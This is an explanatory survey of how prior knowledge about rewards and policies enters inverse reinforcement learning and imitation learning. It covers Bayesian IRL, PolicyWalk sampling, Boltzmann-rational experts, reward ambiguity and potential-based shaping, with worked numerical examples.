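# Prior knowledge about rewards and values in inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning

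## Learning from demonstrations and why the data need help

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out how to act from recordings of an expert, who may be a person or another program. The recordings, or demonstrations, pair each state (the situation the expert faced) with the action the expert took. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to infer the expert's goal, in the form of a reward function that assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action.

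Both approaches suit tasks that are easier to show than to specify. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRL has helped to plan routes in Google Maps and to drive autonomous cars through heavy traffic. *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* (Syed and Schapire, 2012) gives the example of an automated agent that answers a company's telephone. Callers rarely make clear whether a conversation satisfied them, so designers have to rely largely on intuition when they write the agent's reward function, and they have to test new strategies on actual customers.

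Demonstrations are often scarce, and even plentiful ones leave questions unanswered. Designers therefore add prior knowledge in the form of assumptions about which goals are plausible or which behaviour is sensible. They fix these assumptions before the learner processes any demonstration.

### Decisions, rewards and values

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The model also has a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

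A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a state s is the total discounted reward it can expect to collect from there:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], where s₀ = s and π chooses the actions.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the value. When a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, the sum stops there and needs no discounting. A state with no reward may still have a high value because it leads to states with high rewards.

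IRL relies heavily on one more quantity. The optimal Q-value Q∗(s, a) is the expected return (the discounted total) from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies a recursive equation:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′) ].

In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the largest Q∗. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such a policy from a given reward. IRL instead infers the reward r from samples of the expert's behaviour, given the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities.

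### Copying actions and inferring rewards

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The state is the input and the expert's action is the correct answer. Training makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible under the policy by minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over all demonstrated state-action pairs. Cloning needs no reward and no model of the environment. It can also work very well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other embodied systems, cites tasks that were solved by policies trained on human demonstrations but not by the competing reinforcement-learning methods.

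Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference between cloning and IRL with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has example routes from an expert driver. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular junction, which does not help at junctions the expert never reached. If the robot uses IRL, it might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs. It can then plan such a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. An inferred reward is also useful when the learner's body or surroundings differ from the expert's, since the best actions may then differ too.

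This flexibility requires an assumption about how a reward produces behaviour. A typical IRL algorithm must also alternate between adjusting the reward and solving for the policy under that reward.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine prior knowledge with data. Let D stand for the demonstrations and h for a hypothesis about the expert, which may be a policy or a reward function. Then

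P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / P(D).

The prior P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis h before observing any demonstrations. The likelihood P(D | h) is the probability of the observed actions D if h were true. Their product, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, is the posterior P(h | D).

When h is a policy, the likelihood is proportional to the product of π(a | s) over the demonstrated state-action pairs, because the transition probabilities contribute the same factor under every hypothesis. When h is a reward function, computing the likelihood requires a model of how the expert's actions depend on rewards, such as one in which the expert favours actions with high optimal Q-values but sometimes errs.

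Many methods report only the MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori), the single hypothesis with the highest posterior density. Taking logarithms turns the search for it into a sum of two terms:

h_MAP = the h that maximises log P(D | h) + log P(h).

A uniform prior makes the second term constant, and the data then decide alone. For policies, Syed and Schapire give the solution in closed form. If K(s, a) counts how often the expert took action a in state s, the MAP estimate is

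π(a | s) = K(s, a) / (sum of K(s, a′) over all actions a′).

(Their version keeps separate counts for each time step.) This is frequency counting, and cloning gives the same result when nothing restricts the form of the policy.

A single best hypothesis can mislead when the posterior has several peaks. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) expect the posterior over rewards to have several peaks, so they prefer to summarize it by its mean.

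### States without demonstrations

In a state the expert never visited, every count is zero, so the frequency formula gives 0/0 and any choice of action fits the data equally well. This is the first gap that prior knowledge has to fill. The gap can be serious, because a learner that makes one mistake may drift into states the expert avoided, where it has even less data to guide it.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, bounded how much less reward a cloned policy earns than the expert in tasks with a finite number of states |S|, a horizon of H steps and N demonstrated episodes. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. It has H chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can forfeit all the remaining reward, so the expected loss is at most about εH². With a deterministic expert, cloning reduces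 ε to the order of |S|/N, so the loss is at most on the order of |S|H²/N. For a task with 100 states and ten steps, each with a reward of up to 1, keeping the worst-case loss near 1 takes on the order of 10,000 episodes.

A better algorithm cannot avoid the bound either. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) describes the kind of environment used to prove this. In each good state, one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to another good state, while every other action leads to a bad state that gives no reward and cannot be left. A learner that reaches a good state missing from the data doesn't know which action the expert would take or what any of the actions does. It has to guess, and a fixed fraction of such guesses lead to the bad state, where it gets no reward for the rest of the episode.

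One remedy is to go back to the expert. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reached, and training resumes on the enlarged data. Gammelli and colleagues call it highly effective across many tasks. But Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, even a learner that can query the expert during its N episodes cannot improve on the order |S|H²/N. With a deterministic expert, knowing the transition probabilities does cut the bound by a factor of at least √H.

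More recent theory seems more favorable to cloning. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the number of demonstrations cloning needs can be independent of the horizon if total costs stay within a controlled range and the policy shares its parameters across time steps. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the condition that the class of policies has limited complexity. This result is consistent with the older bound, which allows an unrelated choice for every state at every step. With shared parameters, demonstrations from one time step also help determine the policy at others, and a small class of policies rules out most ways of behaving where data are missing. A designer who chooses such a class is supplying prior knowledge, though not as a probability distribution.

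### Many rewards for one behaviour

The second gap affects only methods that infer a reward, and more data does not close it. Even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly in every state, many reward functions make that policy optimal. At the extreme, a reward of zero everywhere gives all policies the same value, so all of them are optimal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy and proposed a heuristic that picks the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin.

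The zero reward is easy to dismiss, but other rewards that fit the expert's behavior are harder to rule out. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which the expert keeps returning to a state s₁, where its preferred action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to states s₂ and s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value s₁ itself, or it may return there because s₁ leads to a high reward in s₂ or s₃. The observed policy is consistent with all three explanations.

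If the learner only has to repeat the same behaviour in the same environment, it hardly matters which explanation of the expert's behaviour is true. It matters if a direct route to s₂ opens, because an expert who wanted s₂ all along would take it, while one who wanted s₁ would have no reason to.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study this kind of transfer. They call the set of all rewards consistent with the expert's policy the feasible set. They consider three common models of how experts choose, two of which allow for imperfect choices. The policy does not identify a single reward under any of these models. The models with imperfect experts eliminate some candidates (a reward of zero would imply random behaviour, which most experts do not show), but the feasible set is unbounded under all three.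 Rewards in this set can lead to different policies once the environment changes, so a learner that plans in a new setting needs some way to choose among them.

How a prior should be tested depends on which of the two gaps it fills. A prior that makes up for missing demonstrations should lose influence as data accumulate, so any error in it will matter less. When a prior is used to choose among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, it keeps its full influence however many demonstrations are added, and observing the same expert in the same environment for longer will not reveal an error in it.

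### A two-action example

A very small problem is enough to compare the methods. The learner makes one decision between two actions, a and b, and nothing happens afterwards. It has four demonstrations, in which the expert chose a three times and b once. The designer has a rough belief that b is worth 1 and a is worth 0.

If the expert chooses a with probability p, the likelihood of the four choices is p³(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.75, the observed frequency of three out of four. But four choices are weak evidence for 0.75 over 0.5. Their probability is about 0.105 under the best-fitting policy and 0.0625 under a policy that flips a fair coin, a ratio of only 1.7. Under a uniform prior on p, the posterior probability that the expert prefers b is still 19 per cent.

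The rewards are ambiguous here too. Because nothing follows the decision, each action's optimal Q-value is its reward. Rewards of 1 for a and 0 for b favor a by the same amount as rewards of 11 and 10, so observing more choices cannot distinguish the two pairs.

The rough belief contradicts the data. Under this belief, the policy obtained by frequency counting is worth only 0.25, and the best policy always chooses b (p = 0). Each method below uses the same four choices and the same belief, so its result shows how far the belief overrides the expert.

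Prior knowledge can enter such a problem through the reward, the policy or a constraint. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the first approach, which starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it using the demonstrations. Syed and Schapire place the prior on policies instead, giving a policy a higher prior probability the more value it earns under a rough reward function. In the third approach, the learner maximises a simple reward that encodes rules of thumb about good behaviour, but only among policies that agree closely enough with the demonstrations.

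## Priors over reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL updates a prior over reward functions. It requires the environment's transition probabilities and a model of how the expert's actions depend on the reward.

### From rewards to actions

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the reward depends only on the state and that its absolute value is at most Rmax. They also assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, rather than, for example, exploring, and follows the same policy throughout. Because the policy is fixed, the demonstrated actions are independent once the reward is known, so their probabilities can be multiplied.

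An expert who wants a high total reward should tend to pick actions with high optimal Q-values. The paper therefore makes the probability of a demonstrated pair grow exponentially with its optimal Q-value under the reward R:

P(s, a | R) = (1/Z) exp( β Q∗(s, a; R) ).

The number β expresses how much confidence the designer has in the expert's choices. Multiplying over all the demonstrations and by the prior P(R) gives the posterior:

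P(R | D) = (1/Z′) exp( β × sum of Q∗(sᵢ, aᵢ; R) over the demonstrations ) P(R).

The expert in this model may make mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The learner can also work from a few observed actions, without the expert's complete policy.

### Why the normaliser matters

The factor Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The 2007 paper treats Z as a constant and drops it, because the sampling algorithm needs only the ratio of the posterior at two rewards. P(D) cancels in this ratio because it is the same for every reward. But Z sums exp(βQ∗) over the choices the expert could have made, and those Q-values change with the reward, so Z does not cancel.

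Later papers write the normaliser out separately for each state:

P(a | s, R) = exp( β Q∗(s, a; R) ) / (sum of exp( β Q∗(s, a′; R) ) over all actions a′).

This function is the softmax, and an expert who follows it is Boltzmann-rational. With β = 0 the expert acts at random. If one of two actions has a Q-value higher by 1, the expert picks it with probability 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.993 when β = 5. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used the softmax, also put a prior on β, and called the earlier exponential an "ad hoc choice". The softmax is still standard. Bajgar and colleagues use it in their 2026 method, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) extends the Boltzmann-rational model to demonstrations from several experts.

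*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives an example in which ignoring the normaliser leads a robot to infer the wrong reward. The robot has to learn whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically, and it considers one reward function for each preference. Under the "horizontal" reward, a horizontal cup earns −5 and a vertical one about −12.9. Under the "vertical" reward, a horizontal cup earns about −1.6 and a vertical one earns 0. If the person holds the cup horizontally, a robot that ignores the normaliser compares −5 with −1.6 and infers that the person wants the cup vertical. The normaliser would account for the alternatives under each reward: −5 is the best possible score under the "horizontal" reward, and −1.6 is the worst possible under the "vertical" one.

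Hoegerman and Losey apply the exponential to whole trajectories instead of single actions, but the problem is the same. They prove that ignoring the normaliser is harmless if it has the same value for every reward, but this condition is hard to meet in practice.

### Five priors and what they express

Ramachandran and Amir suggest drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution if the designer knows of no connection between states. Four of their five priors have this form.

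- The uniform prior gives equal density to all rewards between −Rmax and Rmax. It suits a designer who knows only the range, although equal density over rewards does not mean equal probability for every policy.
- The Gaussian prior has a density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²). It expresses a belief that most states have a reward close to zero.
- The Laplace prior has a density proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ). It also favours rewards near zero, but it makes a few large ones less surprising.
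- The Beta prior has a density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/Rmax lies between 0 and 1. It has peaks at both ends of the range and is meant for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.
- The Ising prior, which comes from a model of magnetism, links the rewards of neighbouring states.

One reward of 2 lowers the log-probability as much as four rewards of 1 under a Gaussian prior, but only as much as two under a Laplace prior. The Laplace prior is therefore the better choice if the designer expects a few states to matter a great deal.

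The Beta density in the paper is symmetric, so it makes a high reward as probable as a low one. To express the belief that goals are rare, the designer would need unequal exponents that put more weight on low rewards.

The Ising prior has the form

P(R) = (1/Z) exp( −J × sum of R(s)R(s′) over neighbouring pairs − H × sum of R(s) over all states ).

J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, neighbours tend to agree only if J is negative. For example, if H is zero, J is −0.5 and rewards can only be +1 or −1, two neighbours with no other connections are e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to have equal rewards as opposite ones. Such a prior lets the learner use evidence about one state to infer the rewards of nearby states that the expert never visited. Later methods learn this kind of structure from data.

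### The two-action example with a Gaussian prior

In the two-action example, the expert chose a three times and b once. Suppose that the two rewards have independent standard normal priors (mean 0, variance 1) and that β = 1. The softmax depends only on the gap d = r(a) − r(b), and it gives a the probability

p(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Without a prior, the best fit is p = 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The difference between two independent standard normal variables has variance 2, so the prior adds −d²/4 to the log-likelihood. The MAP estimate maximises

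3 log p(d) + log(1 − p(d)) − d²/4.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3 − 4p(d) = d/2, so d ≈ 0.68. The estimated rewards are about 0.34 for a and −0.34 for b, and the model predicts that the expert chooses a with probability 0.66. The prior has moved the prediction from 0.75 towards 0.5. A learner that maximises the inferred reward would choose a every time, even though the posterior probability that the expert prefers b is about 20 per cent.

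The designer roughly believed that b is worth 1 and a is worth 0. The designer can include this belief by raising the prior mean of r(b) to 1 and keeping both variances at 1. The condition becomes 3 − 4p(d) = (d + 1)/2, the gap falls to about 0.34 and the predicted probability of a falls to 0.58. The belief weakens the preference for a without reversing it. A firmer belief, with a variance below 0.5 for each reward, would make b the preferred action.

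Demonstrations do not change the learner's beliefs about the sum r(a) + r(b), because the likelihood depends only on the gap, and the sum and the gap are independent under this prior. After 400 demonstrations in the same proportions, the estimated gap under the standard normal priors would be about 1.09, close to the estimate from the data alone, but the distribution of the sum would be unchanged.

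If the learner in this example treated the normaliser as a constant, the likelihood would be proportional to exp(3r(a) + r(b)), which grows whenever either reward grows. With standard normal priors, the MAP rewards would be 3 and 1, and the softmax probability of a would be 0.88, which is higher than the expert's actual frequency. With a uniform prior, both rewards would rise to Rmax, and the learner would conclude that the expert was indifferent between a and b.

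### Sampling with PolicyWalk

With more than a few states, the posterior has no convenient formula. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that wander through the possible answers in such a way that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its probability. The average of the visited rewards is then an estimate of the posterior mean. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors, each of which lists one reward per state:

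1. Pick a random reward vector R on the grid and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring vector R̃ at random and compute the Q-values of the current policy π under R̃.
3. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π chooses, π is no longer optimal. In that case, compute the new optimal policy, starting from π.
4. Move to R̃ if its posterior density is at least as high as that of R. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities, and stay at R if the move fails.
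5. Return to step 2.

Keeping track of the policy reduces computation. While the policy stays the same, its Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and are quick to compute. When the policy changes, the new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few steps of planning are enough to find it.

The paper proves that with a uniform prior and N states, the walk takes on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps to get within an error ε of the posterior. The proof omits the likelihood's normaliser and requires Rmax to shrink in proportion to 1/N. The authors do not consider this a real restriction, because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But scaling the rewards does change the likelihood, which depends on β times the rewards. If Rmax shrinks while β stays fixed, the modelled expert's choices become more random as the number of states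 grows. If β rises to compensate, the bound grows exponentially with N.

In practice, planning takes the most computation. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note that the original approach may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. They avoid this by sampling Q-values first and computing rewards from them. Researchers still use PolicyWalk on small problems. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines it with a newer sampler to choose which demonstrations to request next.

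### From a posterior to a policy

A learner with a distribution over rewards still has to choose one policy, and different rewards may have different optimal policies. As an estimate of the reward, the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for this mean reward also loses the least value on average.

The proof rests on the fact that a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards. Write R as a vector with one entry per state, V^π(R) for the vector of values and T^π for the matrix of transition probabilities under π. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

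V^π(R) = R + γ T^π V^π(R), so V^π(R) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R.

The matrix (I − γT^π)⁻¹ does not depend on R. The expected value of π over the posterior therefore equals its value under the mean reward R̄:

E[ V^π(R) ] = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ E[R] = V^π(R̄).

A policy that is optimal for R̄ makes the right-hand side as large as possible in every state at once. The expected loss in a state s is

E[ V∗(s, R) − V^π(s, R) ] = E[ V∗(s, R) ] − V^π(s, R̄),

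where V∗(s, R) is the value that an expert with reward R could achieve. The first term does not depend on π, so the policy with the highest value under R̄ has the lowest expected loss. It also has the lowest expected sum of losses over all states.

The theorem in the paper covers every way of combining the losses of different states, but the proof covers only their sum. The policy with the smallest expected sum may not be the best under another combination, such as the maximum. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable. Policy A loses 1 in one state under the first reward and 1 in another state under the second. Policy B loses 1 and 1.1 in those two states under the first reward and nothing under the second. A has the smaller expected total loss, 1 against 1.05, but if only the worst-affected state under each reward counts, A's expected loss is 1 and B's is 0.55.

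The result for the sum also holds in new environments, because values are linear in rewards for any transition probabilities. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this fact to plan with the posterior mean in environments that differ from the original one. Averaging also suits methods without an explicit model of the expert. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. Their example algorithm minimises squared error, so with enough data the network's prediction approaches the mean reward given the behaviour.

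### Tests on random problems and dungeons

Ramachandran and Amir compared Bayesian IRL with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution and simulated two imperfect experts. One learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy. The other maximised its reward over slightly fewer future steps than the task required. The Bayesian learner used PolicyWalk with a uniform prior.

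Its inferred rewards were closer to the true ones, and its policies lost less value, with both kinds of expert. The uniform prior did not match the Gaussian distribution of the true rewards, so the gain did not depend on a correct prior. Much of the gain may come from the likelihood, which allows for mistakes, while Ng and Russell's basic formulation assumes an optimal expert. On a problem with 16 states, the posterior also looked similar to the set of generated rewards that had led to the same demonstrations.

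Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis were less impressed when they tried the method in exploratory experiments. The starting reward mattered most, and the sampler improved on it only slightly, but consistently.

In their second test, Ramachandran and Amir examined whether an informative prior helps. They generated adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state was described by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has a key or whether a door is locked. Some of these features do not always affect the reward. For example, it no longer matters whether the door is locked once the agent has picked up the treasure. Neighbouring states therefore often have similar rewards, which the Ising prior encodes. The Ising prior recovered the rewards more accurately than the uniform and Gaussian priors. The comparison did not measure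 whether the resulting policies were also better.

### Other methods as a prior and a likelihood

The Bayesian formulation also helps to explain methods that do not mention priors. Ramachandran and Amir state, without giving a proof, that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, give a modern version of the algorithm. Among the bounded rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, it finds the one that maximises

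(sum over states of the margin between the expert's action and the next best) − λ × (sum over states of |R(s)|).

The second term is the logarithm of a Laplace prior, apart from constants. A larger λ corresponds to a narrower prior, and Zhu and colleagues show that above a certain λ the best reward is zero everywhere. The first term corresponds to a log-likelihood that grows linearly with the summed margins, whereas the logarithm of the softmax levels off once the expert's action is clearly the best. With a softmax likelihood, the two methods can therefore return different rewards even though they share a prior.

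*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) shows that if the expert is optimal, the MAP reward under a Gaussian prior is the solution of a convex quadratic programme.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this reading to five methods. They replaced the likelihood with the more general form exp(β f(D; R)), in which f scores how well a reward R agrees with the demonstrations D. Each method then amounts to a choice of f and a prior:

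| Method | What the score f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories | The expert's value minus the optimal value under R | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same difference, as a linear or squared penalty | Gaussian |
| Multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning | How far the optimal policy for R outperforms the expert on the reward feature where it does worst by comparison | Uniform |
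| Policy matching | The squared difference between the policy for R and the expert's action frequencies, with a minus sign | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | The log-probability of the demonstrations under a maximum-entropy model of behaviour | Uniform |

Four of the five methods use a uniform prior, so they differ only in how they score agreement with the expert. A designer who knows something about the reward could add an informative prior to any of them.

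Choi and Kim also argued that learners should use the MAP reward instead of the posterior mean. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the left end. The expert always chooses the first action. Even with Gaussian priors centred on the true rewards of the two ends, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chose the wrong action at the left end, while the optimal policy for the MAP reward was correct in every state.

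The theorem about the mean still holds, because it concerns the average loss over all rewards in the posterior, not the loss under one true reward. The rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so an average of rewards from the set stays in it. But the softmax leaves some probability for rewards outside the set, because the expert might have made a mistake, and these rewards pull the mean out of the set. The mean is the better choice if the model's allowance for mistakes is realistic, but that allowance can mislead the learner when the expert is optimal, as in the chain.

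In Choi and Kim's larger experiments, whether the MAP estimate or the mean did better depended on the prior and the measure. They used grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells, divided into regions with one reward each, and ten demonstrations of 50 steps. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate did better in all four settings where they could compare the two. On the smallest problem, with 36 regions, its policy lost 0.16 in value, compared with 2.21 for the mean. With a uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true rewards in all four settings, but the MAP policy lost less value in three of them. They estimated the mean with MCMC, which takes much longer to converge than the gradient method they used for the MAP estimate, so some of the mean's losses may reflect imperfect sampling.

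The same experiments show that a prior can affect the estimated rewards much more than the resulting policy. On the smallest problem, replacing the uniform prior with the correct Gaussian one reduced the MAP estimate's distance to the true rewards from 4.45 to 0.83. The value lost by its policy hardly changed, going from 0.13 to 0.16.

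## What a reward prior implies about behaviour

A prior over rewards is also a prior over policies, because each reward makes some policies optimal and others not. If the expert always acts optimally, the prior probability of a policy π is the probability of drawing a reward that makes it optimal:

P(π) = P( R such that π is optimal under R ).

A designer who spreads the prior evenly over rewards may therefore favour some kinds of behaviour without intending to.

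### Three end states and four policies

Suppose an expert first chooses between left and right. Left leads to an end state L. Right leads to another choice, between the end states X and Y. The designer knows nothing about the expert's preferences, so the prior treats the rewards of the three end states as independent and uniform between −1 and 1. All other rewards are zero, and the discount factor is close to 1, so the extra step on the right barely reduces the value of the rewards reached that way.

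A full policy specifies an action at both choices, even if the agent never reaches the choice between X and Y. The optimal policy depends only on how the three rewards rank, and the six possible rankings are equally probable.

| Policy | Rankings that make it optimal | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left; X if given the choice | L > X > Y | 1/6 |
| Left; Y if given the choice | L > Y > X | 1/6 |
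| Right, then X | X > Y > L and X > L > Y | 1/3 |
| Right, then Y | Y > X > L and Y > L > X | 1/3 |

Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner thus expects the expert to go right with probability 2/3. Replacing the uniform distribution with a Gaussian or Laplace one does not change this probability, because the six rankings remain equally probable. With nine end states on the right, the probability would be 0.9. It would also be 0.9 if the designer described X as eight separate cells with independent rewards, even though the environment would be the same.

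Whether this is a bias depends on what should be equally probable. An expert with such rewards ends up in L, X or Y with probability 1/3 each, which looks neutral. If each of the four policies had probability 1/4, the expert would end up in L half the time, so no prior can be uniform over both end states and policies.

Lazzati and Metelli want all full policies to be equally probable, and they use a similar example to prove that a uniform prior over rewards doesn't achieve this. In state s₁, the agent can stay and earn r₁₁ at every step, or move to s₂, where it remains forever and chooses between rewards r₂₁ and r₂₂ at each step. As the discount factor approaches 1, the single reward for moving stops mattering. The policy that stays in s₁, and would choose r₂₁ in s₂, is then optimal when r₁₁ ≥ r₂₁ ≥ r₂₂. If all four rewards lie between −1 and 1, this condition covers a volume of 8/3 out of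 16, so the policy has probability 1/6 instead of the 1/4 that each of the four deterministic policies would have if they were equally probable. The bias comes from the layout of the environment. If the transition probabilities are also uniformly random, all deterministic policies receive equal weight on average.

The uniform prior also favours some policies over others when the expert sometimes errs. In the two-action example with β = 1, an expert who chooses a with probability p must have a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). The rewards with this gap form a line across the box. The line's length, measured along one axis, is 2 for p = 0.5 but only about 0.90 for p = 0.75, the observed frequency. For p above 0.88 the line lies outside the box, so the prior gives those policies zero probability.

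Ramachandran and Amir's rewards depend only on the state, which can rule out a policy. Lazzati and Metelli consider two states in which one action stays and the other switches. Always switching is optimal only if the two states have equal rewards, which has probability zero under any continuous prior. A learner with such a prior would interpret an expert who prefers to alternate as one who is indifferent or makes mistakes.

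The tendency to favour the side with more options is fairly general. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied it to find out whether agents with arbitrary goals would tend to gain control over their surroundings. They take a reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how often each action is optimal. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then under certain symmetry conditions the first action is optimal for at least as many reassignments as the second. In the example above, right is optimal in four of the six. Reassigning states leaves a prior with independent, identically distributed rewards unchanged, so under such a prior the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal as the other.

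According to the theory, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward to steer towards larger sets of end states. In Pac-Man, for example, most would make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, since being caught leads to a single final state and staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. But people's goals are not random assignments of numbers to states, and Turner and colleagues point out that counting all reassignments equally does not make them equally likely in practice.

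### Changes in reward that leave behaviour unchanged

Enough demonstrations of the choice between left and right would outweigh prior odds of two to one, but other features of a reward prior keep their influence however much data the learner has. The main example is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999.

Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For every move from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a whole path, the additions sum to

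[ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + γ[ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + γ²[ γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) ] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (If the task ends, the potential of the end state has to be zero.) The value of every policy from a state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s). The optimal Q-values follow from the recursive equation:

Q∗_new(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[ V∗(s′) − Φ(s′) ] = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s).

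All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational expert does not change either, because the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels:

exp( β(Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s)) ) / (sum of exp( β(Q∗(s, a′) − Φ(s)) ) over a′) = exp( βQ∗(s, a) ) / (sum of exp( βQ∗(s, a′) ) over a′).

The two rewards give every possible set of demonstrations the same likelihood. By Bayes' rule,

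P(r_new | D) / P(r | D) = P(r_new) / P(r).

The right-hand side does not contain D, so the prior alone determines how the learner weighs the two rewards. In the two-action example, shaping raises or lowers r(a) and r(b) together, which is why the demonstrations had no effect on their sum. If a learner treats the softmax normaliser as a constant, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Its likelihood is then higher when potentials are low in the states the expert visited, although these potentials do not affect the expert's choices.

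When choices leave individual rewards undetermined, the learner's estimates depend on the prior. Suppose a route has two stages with rewards u and v, and the alternative has one stage with reward w. With a discount factor near 1, choices between the routes reveal only u + v − w. If this difference is 1.5, the most probable rewards under independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance are u = v = 0.5 and w = −0.5. Independent Laplace priors with mean zero and equal scale give these rewards the same density as u = 1.5 with v = w = 0, or v = 1.5 with u = w = 0. If a new road later leads directly to the second stage, the learner's estimate of v will depend on the shape of the prior.

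### What remains undetermined

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a known policy. Their expert is soft-optimal, meaning that it maximises reward plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of its choices. The rewards that produce a policy π are then

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

with one reward for each function v. This v turns out to be the expert's value function, including the entropy bonus. The last two terms are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v, so shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in this model.

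Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and five actions, the reward has 500 unknowns. The policy's probabilities sum to one in each state, so it supplies only 400 independent numbers, leaving 100 unknowns. Lazzati and Metelli prove a corresponding formula for Boltzmann-rational experts. An expert who is always optimal leaves more of the reward undetermined, because the expert's choices don't reveal how much worse the rejected actions are.

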